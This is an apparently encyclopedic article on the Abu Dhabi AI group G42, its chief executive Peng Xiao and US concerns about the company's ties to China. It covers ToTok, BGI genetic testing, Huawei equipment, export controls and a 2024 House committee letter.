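# G42, Peng Xiao and the controversy over the company's ties to China

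## The founding of G42, Peng Xiao and the group's companies, 2018–2023

G42, registered as Group 42 Holding Ltd, is an artificial intelligence group in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It opened in 2018. Its companies run data centers and hospitals, rent out computing power, train language models and sell data-analysis software to governments and police forces. The chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The chief executive, Peng Xiao, spent about fifteen years at an American software company and used to be a US citizen.

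In its first five years, G42 worked closely with Chinese companies while also signing agreements with American ones, including Microsoft and OpenAI. US intelligence agencies warned that American technology and genetic data could reach China through G42. In January 2024 the chairman of a House of Representatives committee asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, and the following month the company said it had given up its investments in China. By July 2026 a US rule named G42 as an approved recipient of advanced chips. The dispute over G42 concerns its Chinese suppliers as well as who owns the company, who runs it and what its units sell.

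### Ownership and control

Accounts differ on who founded G42. Katrina Northrop named Sheikh Tahnoon in a December 2023 article for The Wire China, a news magazine on Chinese business. Some company profiles name Peng Xiao, who has run the group from the start. The "G" stands for "group", and the 42 comes from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where it is the answer to the ultimate question of life.

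Control of G42 is easier to establish, because the group had to disclose it in a US securities filing on its shares in vTv Therapeutics, an American drug developer. The shares belong to G42 Investments AI Holding, a wholly owned subsidiary of Group 42 Holding. The majority shareholder of Group 42 Holding is RGH1 Investment SPV, which the filing calls "Royal Group" and whose "ultimate beneficial owner" is Sheikh Tahnoon. Press accounts agree with the filing. *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023), published in Fortune, calls him the controlling shareholder.

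Sheikh Tahnoon, a brother of the Emirati president, has been national security adviser since February 2016 and a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi since March 2023. He also oversees International Holding Company, the country's most valuable listed firm, and heads a state investment fund worth $853 billion, according to *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (Mazzetti and Wong, 2023), the New York Times article that first reported Washington's pressure on G42. Senior Emirati officials often hold several posts, but few hold this many. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, told the Times that the sheikh's companies were "master classes in blending state power and business."

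Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the Abu Dhabi government, took a minority stake in G42 in 2020 and transferred two information technology companies, Injazat and Khazna, to the group as part of the deal. Neither side disclosed the size of the investment. Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, reportedly paid $800 million for another minority stake in April 2021, well before the public controversy began. Mubadala's head, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, and Silver Lake's head, Egon Durban, sit on G42's board with the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance. Microsoft's president joined the board after Microsoft invested in 2024.

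### Peng Xiao's career

Mazzetti and Wong found nothing online about Peng Xiao's life before college, which they thought rare for the head of a prominent company. His LinkedIn account, as reported by Asia Times, lists a bachelor's degree from Hawaii Pacific University in 1994, a master's from George Washington University in 1997, and work at MicroStrategy from 1999 to 2014. MicroStrategy is a Virginia company that makes business intelligence software, which turns a firm's records into reports and charts.

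His titles there were senior executive vice president, chief technology officer and chief information officer, according to his official biography, Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's *Peng Xiao*, which also credits him with leading research and development across the product range. The biography gives his time in the software industry as "a decade", but the LinkedIn dates add up to fifteen years. Loose wording could explain the difference.

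In 2015 Peng Xiao moved to Abu Dhabi to run Pegasus, a technology company whose intended customers included police forces. (It is unrelated to the Pegasus spyware made by the Israeli firm NSO Group.) In 2017 Pegasus agreed with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to develop surveillance technology for police. He stayed until 2018, when he became chief executive of the new G42.

Critics of Peng Xiao's record usually start with Pegasus's parent, DarkMatter, a cybersecurity firm that the Emirati businessman Faisal al-Bannai founded in 2014 or 2015. DarkMatter advertised defensive work, such as protecting networks and sweeping rooms for bugs, and by early 2018 about 80 percent of its business came from the UAE government and related bodies. From 2016 it was the contractor for Project Raven, a secret operation in which former US intelligence operatives helped the Emirates hack the phones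 and computers of other governments, militants and human rights activists. Reuters exposed the project in January 2019. In September 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay $1.68 million in a deal with US prosecutors that deferred criminal charges against them.

Peng Xiao's connection to this is less clear. In its chairman's letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) called DarkMatter "a corporate affiliate of G42" but cited no shareholding to support the description. The letter and The Wire China both link him to DarkMatter through his job at Pegasus, but neither reports that he took part in Project Raven.

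Xiao gave up his American citizenship for Emirati citizenship at some point after he moved to the UAE. US officials had told the Times about the change, and he confirmed it on stage at a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi two days after the newspaper's article appeared in November 2023. He said he had come to the country almost nine years earlier in answer to "a call to action from this nation" and "was very happy to join the citizenship of the UAE", Gordon reported.

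His authority inside the group is broad. As group chief executive he draws up its business and investment strategies and oversees the operating companies. He also chairs the board of the health care subsidiary, according to M42's *Peng Xiao*, and the investment committee of the G42 Expansion Fund, a $10 billion technology fund that the group launched with the Abu Dhabi Growth Fund in August 2022. Outside G42, he chairs Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi, a hospital, and helped found the board of trustees of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. He has a seat, too, on the council that develops Abu Dhabi's policies on artificial intelligence, so he helps to shape policy for an industry in which he runs the leading local company. (His posts in Chinese companies belong to the account of G42's Chinese partners.)

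Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the Californian chipmaker Cerebras, called Peng Xiao "a visionary" to Mazzetti and Wong. Feldman had a reason to praise him, since Cerebras and G42 were then building a supercomputer together at a cost of about $100 million.

### The main companies

G42 built much of its business by buying and merging companies, often ones that already belonged to the Abu Dhabi state. The table describes the five main subsidiaries as of the end of 2023, with later changes where they matter.

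| Company | Business | How it came about | Scale and stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | AI research, including the Arabic-English language model Jais | Began as the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence; merged into Core42 in October 2023 and separated again in 2024 | Launched Jais in August 2023 with Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University |
| Khazna | Data centers | Came from Mubadala in November 2020; combined its sites with those of the telecoms group e& in a deal of 2021–2022 | Three sites and 40 megawatts in 2020; twelve sites and a projected 300 megawatts after the merger; G42 60%, e& 40% |
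| Presight | Data analysis for governments, police and companies | Started within G42 in 2020; joined the Abu Dhabi stock exchange in March 2023 | Share offering raised about $496 million; G42 kept the majority |
| M42 | Hospitals, clinics and diagnostics | Merger of G42 Healthcare and Mubadala Health, announced in October 2022 and launched in April 2023 | More than 20,000 employees and 480 clinics in 26 countries |
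| Core42 | Cloud computing and AI services | Merger of G42 Cloud, Injazat and Inception in October 2023 | Subsidiary of G42 |

Operators measure a data center in megawatts because the electricity available to its computers limits how many chips it can run. Khazna matters more than any other part of the group to arguments about advanced chips, because a large share of those chips would have to sit in data centers like Khazna's. In February 2025 e& announced that it would sell its 40 percent stake in Khazna to G42, Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor.

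G42 had about 25,000 employees in 2024, most of them at M42. Asia Times, citing the group's website, reported that G42's AI research team had grown from 30 people to more than 22,000 in five years, but the larger number makes sense only as a count of all staff, including nurses.

Presight's finances are the easiest to follow because it sells shares to the public. It offered 1,359,680,000 new shares, equal to 24.24 percent of its capital, at 1.34 dirhams each, according to the offer notice on Zawya (2023), a Middle Eastern business news site. At that price, the shares were worth about 1.82 billion dirhams, or the $496 million in the table. Group 42 Holding remained the majority shareholder.

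G42 has since reduced its stake in Presight. In 2024 Presight agreed to acquire 51 percent of AIQ, which G42 and the state oil company ADNOC had set up in 2020 to build AI for the energy industry. ADNOC gave up 11 percent of AIQ in exchange for 4 percent of Presight from G42, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. In September 2025 G42 sold about 2 percent of Presight to institutions at 3.12 dirhams a share, more than double the original price, and kept roughly 68.5 percent (G42, 2025).

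Presight attracts attention because of its customers, which include the UAE government, the Maldives police and Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, according to The Wire China. At the World Police Summit in 2023, the company showed a robotic police dog and a "forensic lab" for processing the contents of phones and laptops. "Law enforcement is our main pillar", its chief technology officer, Zhou Xiaodong, said in a video from the event. Zhou and Peng Xiao had both worked earlier at MicroStrategy and Pegasus. This overlap shows staff moving from one business with police customers to another, though it does not make Presight a continuation of Pegasus.

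### The ToTok affair

Little more than a year after its founding, G42 faced its first international scandal over ToTok, a free app for messages, voice calls and video calls. The app came out in 2019 in the United Arab Emirates, which blocks internet calls on Skype and similar services. By December of that year, it had 7.9 million downloads and nearly two million daily users.

On December 22, 2019, The New York Times, citing US intelligence assessments and its own investigation, reported that the Emirati government was using ToTok to track users' conversations, movements, relationships and appointments, as well as the sounds and images on their phones. The app worked as users expected and got its broad access to their phones through permissions they granted. It contained no malware and exploited no security flaw.

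The Times described ToTok's developer, Breej Holding, as a front for DarkMatter and reported that G42 was the app's sole registered shareholder. Pax AI, which Peng Xiao ran, stored the app's data, according to a 2019 American intelligence assessment that Mazzetti and Wong later described.

Google and Apple removed ToTok from their stores on December 19 and 20, after the paper's inquiries and just before it published. Google let the app back on January 3, 2020, then removed it again in mid-February. Breej called the spying story a "shameless fabrication" and said that users decided what data to share. Giacomo Ziani, who presented himself as a co-founder, also denied any surveillance but confirmed that he had bought the code of YeeCall, a Chinese messaging app. The Emirati telecommunications regulator pointed to the country's privacy laws and did not address the allegations directly.

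Both sides thus agree that the code came from China. The surveillance allegation is disputed and rests largely on intelligence assessments that the US government has not published. Marczak, who studied ToTok's corporate links, carefully described an opportunity for surveillance when he told the Times in 2023 that the app's encryption did not stop G42 from reading users' conversations and that ToTok "could have fed" a great deal of data to Emirati intelligence. Apple and Google took the allegation seriously enough to remove the app, which is some evidence but far from proof of what Emirati officials did with the data.

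### How US export controls work

The ToTok affair concerned Emirati surveillance. U.S. officials later worried that American technology might reach China through the Emirates, and the law governing such cases uses specialized terms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls, mainly on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The same advanced AI chip, for example, can train a chatbot or analyze surveillance footage. For many such items, the seller needs an export license, which is government permission to send the item to a named foreign recipient.

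BIS also keeps the Entity List. According to Space War, foreign organizations on it need government authorization to obtain the US items and technologies it covers. In March 2023 BIS added units of BGI, a Shenzhen genomics group and a G42 partner. A listing would seriously harm a group like G42, which was then turning to American suppliers for its computers, even though it does not forbid all business with a company or freeze its assets.

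Diversion is the transfer of controlled technology from an approved recipient to one that is not allowed to have it. Suppose an American chipmaker obtains a license to sell 1,000 chips to a data center in Abu Dhabi. If the data center then ships 100 of them to a company on the Entity List, that is diversion, and an inspector who counts the chips may notice that some are missing. But the operator could also leave all 1,000 in their racks and let the barred company use them over the internet. An inspector would then count all 1,000 chips, even though the barred company was using their computing power.

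In its letter about G42, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party raised the possibility that hardware and software could go to the group's Chinese affiliates, and that Huawei could gain access to advanced computing through partners like G42. Peng Xiao had already said at the Fortune conference that G42 could keep its American partners' data safe while the company held it, but that once data or models reach a customer, "you don't have that type of control anymore."

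## Chinese partners and the warnings of US intelligence, 2019–2023

G42's best-documented work with Chinese companies began in medicine. In December 2019 it joined the Shenzhen genomics group BGI and the Abu Dhabi Department of Health in the Population Genome Program, a project to map the genes of Emirati citizens and use the results in their health care. According to the Abu Dhabi renewable energy company Masdar (2020), G42 had a supercomputer, Artemis, that could analyze the data. BGI, the world's largest genetic sequencing company, had long produced such data. A few months later, the two companies began working on the response to the pandemic.

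### The testing laboratory and the vaccine

In March 2020 G42 and BGI turned an empty commercial building in Masdar City, a district of Abu Dhabi, into a COVID-19 PCR laboratory in 14 days. G42 announced a capacity of tens of thousands of tests a day and called the laboratory the first of its scale outside China, while Masdar wrote of "thousands". G42 ran the laboratory in collaboration with BGI, which supplied the test kits, according to Saudi Gazette (2020). The project annoyed the White House at a time when the United States was short of tests, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese genetic firm BGI raises White House ire*.

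G42's partner for vaccines was Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned pharmaceutical company. The two signed an agreement on June 24, 2020, in a video ceremony between Abu Dhabi and Beijing. It put G42 in charge of a Phase III trial in the Emirates under the supervision of the health authorities, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE launches world's first phase III clinical trial of inactivated COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). A Phase III trial gives a vaccine to thousands of people to find out whether it prevents the disease. Sinopharm's vaccine contained inactivated virus, which cannot cause an infection.

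More than 1,000 volunteers in China had already produced antibodies after two doses, according to Gulf News' *Trials are for the world's first Phase III trials of COVID-19 vaccine*. The Emirati trial started in mid-July with room for 15,000 people, Barrington and Cornwell (2020) reported in *China's Sinopharm begins late stage trial of COVID-19 vaccine in UAE*. The chairman of Abu Dhabi's health department was the first participant. Bahrain then set out to enroll 6,000 more people.

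The plan had included local production from the start. In March 2021 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced on a visit to the Emirates that G42 and Sinopharm would make the vaccine in Abu Dhabi, and the two companies formed a joint venture to supply the Middle East. The vaccine work caused much less trouble than BGI's tests, though Mazzetti and Wong later cited it as a sign of G42's closeness to China, without alleging any misuse of it.

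### The Nevada test kits

In late March 2020 Jim Murren, a former chairman of the casino company MGM who headed Nevada's COVID-19 task force, forwarded the governor's office an email in which Peng Xiao offered G42's help. Murren told the AP that the first proposal was for a "turnkey" laboratory, delivered ready to run, like the one in Abu Dhabi. He wrote to the office that the Emiratis were acting partly as a public service and partly "because they see this as a future investment opportunity for them."

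The Associated Press' *US warned Nevada not to use Chinese COVID tests from UAE*, published in October 2020, bases these details on internal emails that reporters obtained through a public records request. Few accounts of this subject rely so heavily on documents.

In April the Emirates announced a gift of test kits worth an estimated $20 million. Accounts differ on who donated them. The main Associated Press report names the United Arab Emirates, while a shorter AP version cites the Los Angeles Times, which had named Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi and now the Emirati president. BGI said G42 alone had made the donation. The three were close, since the crown prince's brother controlled G42.

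The warning reached Nevada on April 20 in an email from William Puff, a Department of Homeland Security attaché at the US embassy in Abu Dhabi. Puff wrote that G42's tests were "closer to 60% accurate" rather than the 90 percent the company claimed, but he gave no evidence. He also wrote that the embassy was worried about patient privacy and "G42's relationship with the Chinese government and BGI". He added that the State Department's guidance was to decline testing from G42.

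The governor's chief of staff, Michelle White, wrote the same day to University Medical Center, the Las Vegas hospital that had received the supplies. Citing Homeland Security, she "highly" recommended that it stop using the tests and equipment immediately. The state also turned down the laboratory, and Murren said health officials had decided to build their own.

The hospital never used the 250,000 kits for analyzing samples. Its spokesman, Scott Kerbs, said this was because they were "not compliant with UMC's laboratory technology", and did not answer questions about the warnings. The hospital did use 20,000 collection kits from G42, which consisted of swabs and tubes. The emails show that federal officials intervened and that the governor's office acted on their advice, but not whether the hospital would have used the analysis kits without the warnings.

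G42 and the Emirati government did not respond to the Associated Press. BGI replied that it had not known about the donation, had never dealt directly with Nevada, and "has no access to either patient samples or patient data." It pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized its test for emergency use. BGI also denied that the Chinese government owned or funded it, although a 2018 US trade office report had found "evident links to the government" through its leaders' past positions.

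The US embassy in Abu Dhabi quietly refused free testing for its diplomats because of the Chinese involvement. But US authorities did not warn the 75,000 Americans living in the Emirates, where the same tests were widely used and more than 11 million tests had been carried out by October. The State Department explained that it had not judged BGI's tests to be "a threat to safety." This does not quite contradict the embassy's refusal, since a medically safe test can still put privacy at risk, but the residents had the same reason as Nevadans to care about their privacy.

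### How testing could expose genetic data

A swab from the nose or throat picks up some of the patient's own cells along with any virus. The PCR test detects the virus, so a positive or negative result provides no useful information about the patient's genes. To read those genes, someone would have to keep the leftover sample and put it through a sequencer, a machine that reads DNA. They would also need a name or medical record linked to the sample to use the result against a particular person.

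Test kits therefore send nothing to their manufacturer, but a laboratory is a greater risk because its operators handle samples, patient records and the machines that process both. William Evanina, who led the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center until January 2021, made this argument about BGI's offers to American states. He said foreign companies could use testing laboratories to bring in equipment and mine patient data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Chinese biotech firm trying to collect Americans’ DNA data, US officials say*. It was unclear, however, whether BGI or any other testing company could get DNA from the swabs.

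Some of BGI's activities made the suspicion more plausible. The company was selling sequencers as well as tests, and it publicly asked researchers abroad to send in virus data and samples from infected patients. It planned to share these through China's government-funded National GeneBank, according to a Reuters investigation that SABC News carried in 2020. In Abu Dhabi, G42 and BGI planned to add high-throughput sequencing to their laboratory to track mutations of the virus. Tracking mutations is ordinary public health work, but the plan would put machines that could read human DNA in the same building as the patients' samples.

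The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *China's Collection of Genomic and Other Healthcare Data from America* (2021) set out the wider concern, stating that China had for years gathered large sets of health data from around the world, by legal and illegal means. One fear, CyberScoop explained in its account of the warning, was that a foreign intelligence service might learn of an official's past mental illness or genetic vulnerability to addiction and blackmail them for secrets.

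None of this establishes that BGI took data from COVID-19 tests, and US intelligence agencies had offered no public evidence of it when the Nevada story appeared. Reuters later reviewed more than 40 public documents and research papers and found that BGI had worked with China's leading military supercomputing experts. But its January 2021 report, carried by The Fiji Times, said those documents "neither contradict nor support" the suspicion about the tests. The Emirati government insisted that it kept all genetic data private and did not share it with BGI.

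Concerns about the genome program are harder to dismiss than those about the Nevada kits, because the program's purpose was to collect people's genetic data. But a leak would mainly have harmed Emiratis, and there is no public record of one.

### Huawei equipment

G42's computers were a separate concern. US officials told Mazzetti and Wong that Chinese companies, including Huawei, which was under US sanctions, had helped build G42's "stack", the hardware and software on which its services run. A supplier's engineers often install, update and repair such equipment, so if American chips went into the same data centers, Huawei staff might be able to study or use them.

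G42 confirmed part of this. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, told The New York Times in a statement that the company was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware," but did not name Huawei. He said G42 had begun talks with Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure and had turned in 2023 to the American companies Cerebras and Nvidia to upgrade a supercomputer. If his dates are right, G42 was trying to replace its Chinese equipment at least six months before the White House raised the matter with Sheikh Tahnoon in June 2023.

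The amount of Huawei equipment became public only in July 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 had got rid of $150 million worth. *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American super-technologies*, a summary on the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva, gives this figure. It dates G42's founding to 2019, a year late, so its smaller details call for some caution. The sum is larger than the $100 million cost of a supercomputer G42 was also planning with Cerebras, which suggests that Huawei had been a major supplier.

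### Investments and affiliates in China

G42 also owned stakes in Chinese companies. It bought the best-known one, in TikTok's parent company ByteDance, through the 42XFund, a $10 billion technology fund. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 buys ByteDance stake at $220bn valuation* (2023) cited people with knowledge of the deal, who put the stake at more than $100 million.

Sources disagree on the date of the purchase. Mazzetti and Wong placed it in early 2023, and The Wire China also gave that year. But Bloomberg, writing months earlier on March 15, 2023, said only that G42 had bought the shares "in recent months", so the purchase could have happened in late 2022. The Wire China also dated the fund to 2023, whereas Reuters' *Mubadala-backed AI firm G42 sets up $10bn tech fund* (2022) reported its launch on August 18, 2022. The size and date match those of the G42 Expansion Fund, so the two names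 almost certainly refer to one fund.

G42's $100 million stake amounted to about 0.05 percent of ByteDance at a valuation of $220 billion, far too little to give G42 a say in the company. G42 bought the shares from existing investors, so ByteDance received none of the money. The purchase mattered more as a sign of where G42 wanted to invest, at a time when Congress was considering a ban on TikTok. The fund had also hired Jason Hu, a former head of investment at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, to expand in Asia.

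The Wire China went further by searching corporate records, partly through the data platform WireScreen. The table shows the main links it found besides ByteDance.

| Chinese company | Business | Link to G42 or Peng Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus Technology Beijing | Unclear | Opened in 2015 by Pegasus, his former company; Peng Xiao is executive director |
| G42 Shanghai Investment | Investment | G42 subsidiary; Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer, runs it |
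| Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology | Not stated | G42 subsidiary; Zhang Xiaoping runs it |
| Guangzhou HeyGears Technology | 3D printing | G42 invested in 2019; Peng Xiao is vice chairman |
| Jollychic | Online shopping for the Middle East | G42 invested in 2019 |
| JD Industrial Products | Subsidiary of JD.com | 42XFund invested in 2023 |
| Tongdun Technology | Data analysis | Its Singapore arm agreed to work with Presight on AI for governments and companies |

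These records name Zhang Xiaoping, who had been chief operating officer of Yitu Technology, a Chinese AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly helping to monitor and oppress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. They also name Li Xiaoxu, who was both general manager of Beijing Qingzi and supervisor of Pegasus's Chinese subsidiary. Peng Xiao's old and new businesses therefore shared staff in China, as they did in Abu Dhabi.

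These directorships and shareholdings are firm evidence of business ties, but they do not establish that anyone passed on American technology, and many multinational companies have similar ties. The Wire China also reported that two former Huawei executives who had founded YeeCall, the source of ToTok's code, had a new company, Neuxnet, working in the Emirates. The magazine found no connection between Neuxnet and G42. G42 did not address the individual companies in its reply. It wrote of "partnering with leading companies and institutions with shared values" and of an "overwhelmingly positive" response from its clients.

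### The New York Times report of November 27, 2023

The Wire China's investigation followed within days of *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant’s Ties to China*. For that article Mazzetti and Wong interviewed officials, analysts and business executives, some of whom spoke only on condition of anonymity. American agencies had begun to look more closely at G42 around 2020, when Washington agreed to sell F-35 fighter jets to the Emirates and wanted to keep the aircraft's technology away from China. (The sale later fell through.)

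Unnamed US officials said that the CIA had produced a classified profile of Peng Xiao, but Mazzetti and Wong could not establish what it concluded. Intelligence services write profiles of many foreigners who matter to them, including friendly ones, so the profile's existence shows little more than that the CIA was interested in him.

Officials also feared diversion. G42 was buying advanced American technology while working with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and they thought it could become a channel to those companies or to the Chinese government. They believed, too, that G42 was hiding the extent of its work with China. The article described no shipment or transfer that had taken place. (Intelligence from 2022 concerning missiles, which might have strengthened the case, did not become public until 2025.)

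Two officials familiar with intelligence reports said the reports warned that G42's dealings with Chinese companies could give Beijing the genetic data of millions of Americans and others. This is the boldest of the claims and the one with the least public support. The only American episode described alongside it was the Nevada donation, and the hospital there had left the analysis kits unused.

More was publicly known about Presight, the G42 subsidiary that sells data analysis to police forces. Its police customers and its agreement with Tongdun are on record, as the company announced much of this work itself. Officials said that intelligence agencies had scrutinized Presight, and Mazzetti and Wong added that it sold software "nearly identical to products popular with Chinese police". Two products can look alike because they do the same job, so the similarity alone does not show that Presight's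 code came from China or that its data went there.

The article's account of the diplomacy had the most sources, a dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said that the Biden administration had questioned G42's leadership, pressed the company to cut ties with Chinese firms and raised the prospect of sanctions. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, brought up G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House in June 2023. The CIA director, William Burns, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, discussed it on trips to the Emirates that year.

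Kathleen Waters, a National Security Council spokeswoman, would not discuss G42, but said the administration had told the Emiratis of its "strong concerns" that China was seeking military and intelligence advantages through "sensitive U.S. technologies and data". She added that the administration welcomed "progress to date".

The Wall Street Journal gave more details of those talks in July 2026. In the spring of 2023 Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the Emirates had to choose between American and Chinese technology, according to Nasha Niva. In June the Americans gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42, and he agreed to them. Some in Washington still had doubts, and that year the CIA sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether the company could be trusted,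 according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the report.

American suppliers seem to have heard little of this. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told Mazzetti and Wong that he was surprised and that no US official had raised concerns about G42 with his company, even though Cerebras had contracts with the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Department of Energy. Officials may have wanted to keep sensitive diplomacy quiet, but if they feared diversion, Cerebras was an obvious company to warn because it was about to supply G42 with a supercomputer.

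### Peng Xiao's reply

G42 declined the newspaper's request to interview Peng Xiao and did not answer its questions about particular Chinese partners. Al Kaissi said in a statement that the company's operations and licensed technologies "remain in full compliance" with US rules. Much of G42's business with China was legal, so compliance would not settle whether its ties posed a risk.

Peng Xiao answered in person at the Fortune conference on November 29. He said he had not "finished reading" the article because "something more important happened", but he had got the gist. He agreed that people should pay attention to how AI develops and what they use it for. Besides his general assurance about American partners' data, he said G42 allowed no leaks from its data center link in the United States, Gordon reported. He gave the example of Arabic data that G42 sent to California to train models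 on Cerebras machines, according to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations*.

These assurances mostly concerned data moving between G42 and its American partners, but US officials were worried about what might then pass from Abu Dhabi to China. Peng Xiao does not discuss Huawei or BGI in either account of the event. He came closest to addressing the officials' concern when he spoke about losing control of data or models once they reach a customer. In his view, a vendor is not answerable for what its customers then do with them.

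## The House committee's letter and G42's exit from China, December 2023 to 2024

About a week after the Fortune conference, Peng Xiao answered the concerns about China more directly in the Financial Times. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. "We can't." According to Confino's *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (2023), G42 would cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers and phase out purchases from Huawei. Peng Xiao said the US government and American partners had given G42 the impression that it needed to be "very cautious". He added that Chinese companies were, "frankly speaking", not leaders in AI.

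The promise concerned G42's suppliers. Peng Xiao gave no date for removing the Huawei machines G42 already had, and the group still owned its shares in ByteDance.

He also left out that G42 had already come to terms with Washington. The American demand that the Emirates choose a side had led to talks with BIS in 2023, as Bartenstein, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) reported for Bloomberg in *G42 Made Secret Pact with US to Divest from China*. Peng Xiao and Sheikh Tahnoon took part, along with the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, and G42's general counsel, Marty Edelman. Under an understanding reached by the end of the year, G42 would reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment, and in return it would keep its access to American technology, including Nvidia's chips.

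This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks. A G42 spokesman told Bartenstein and colleagues that US officials had not threatened sanctions and that the company simply wanted to work with the best AI companies. The two versions can be reconciled, since G42 depended on Nvidia and BIS officials hardly needed to state what their agency could do to it.

### Gallagher's letter

The understanding was still secret when Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. His letter is dated January 3, 2024, and the committee released it on January 9. Only Gallagher signed it, although the committee is bipartisan. He complained that BIS had failed to restrict G42, and he did not mention any talks with the company.

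Gallagher began with Peng Xiao, who he said ran or belonged to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that "materially support PRC military-civil fusion and human rights abuses". (Military-civil fusion is China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use.) His main example was Pegasus, along with its Beijing subsidiary and its parent, DarkMatter. He pointed out that the State Department had fined former American employees of DarkMatter, but that case concerned hacking for the Emirates, not China.

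He also argued that, without restrictions on G42, products from its American suppliers, including Microsoft and Dell, were at "significant risk" of diversion to G42's Chinese affiliates. He did not cite a case in which this had happened.

Gallagher then named Huawei and BGI as the likely beneficiaries. He wrote that Huawei could get around export controls by using G42's hardware and cloud services, and that BGI could use G42's computers to analyze data it had collected from Americans, "to include millions of pregnant women". For the claim about BGI's data, he cited a 2021 Reuters investigation whose headline refers to "millions of women" but does not call them American.

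The last part of the argument concerned research, and its links are the most indirect:

- In June 2023 G42 signed a research agreement with Petuum, an AI laboratory with roots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The Chinese technology company Tencent had been an early investor in it.
- Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, and Peng Xiao both held senior positions at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which worked with Chinese universities under US export controls.
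- Xing had known Song-Chun Zhu for decades and had lectured with him. Zhu, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had worked on research there that the US Defense Department funded while he belonged to a Chinese government talent program.
- After leaving UCLA in 2020, Zhu founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) with China's science ministry. He had also done joint research with G42's subsidiary Inception.

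Gallagher asked BIS to investigate whether G42 and Peng Xiao were using the partnerships with Petuum, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI for "illicit technology transfer". Shared lectures and joint projects are normal in academic life, so these links are a reason to investigate but reveal little about whether any illicit transfer took place. The research with Inception is the most relevant link because it connects Zhu directly to G42.

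### The evidence behind the letter

Five of the letter's six footnotes cite press reports, from The New York Times, the Associated Press, CNN, Reuters and Newsweek. The sixth cites a study of BIGAI by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Gallagher also credited The Wire China in the text. For other claims, he relied on "documents reviewed by the Committee", which he did not describe or attach.

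| Claim | Gallagher's source | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Peng Xiao's network supports China's military and human rights abuses | Committee documents | The companies' existence, but not the support |
| Peng Xiao is executive director of Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary | The Wire China | Corporate records |
| G42 works with Huawei and BGI | Press reports | G42 had announced its work with BGI and admitted using Chinese hardware |
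| Zhu did US military-funded research while in a Chinese talent program | Newsweek | The published investigation |
| Zhu has ties to Xing and to Inception | Committee documents | Little, as Gallagher listed no lectures or projects |

The most serious accusation therefore has the least public evidence behind it. Gallagher also opened his letter by writing that G42 "works extensively" with China's military and intelligence services, but he did not name an intelligence service or describe any work for one.

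He asked Raimondo to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. Eight were Inception, Presight, Hayat BioTech and five DarkMatter companies in mainland China and Hong Kong. The other five were G42 Shanghai Investment, Pegasus Technology Beijing, Beijing Qingzi, HeyGears and YeeCall, all of which The Wire China had written about weeks earlier. Some of the committee's documents may have been the same kind of corporate records. Khazna, the data center company, was not among the 13.

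Gallagher asked for a detailed explanation by February 2 if Commerce decided against listing any of them. He could not compel a listing, because his committee's role was to investigate and make recommendations.

The committee's summary on its website made two accusations of theft that are not in the letter. Gallagher had written that Zhu did American-funded research while in the Chinese program. In *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP described a scientist "who stole millions of dollars of American military-funded research" and might steal more for G42. The summary also replaced the letter's reference to the risk of diversion from American suppliers with a risk of "CCP directed IP theft".

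### The responses of G42 and the Commerce Department

G42 replied on January 11, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). In its *Statement on the New York Times article*, which also covered the letter, the company "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex". It acknowledged partnering with some Chinese companies and called this standard industry practice. It did not discuss Huawei, BGI, Zhu or any of the 13 companies by name.

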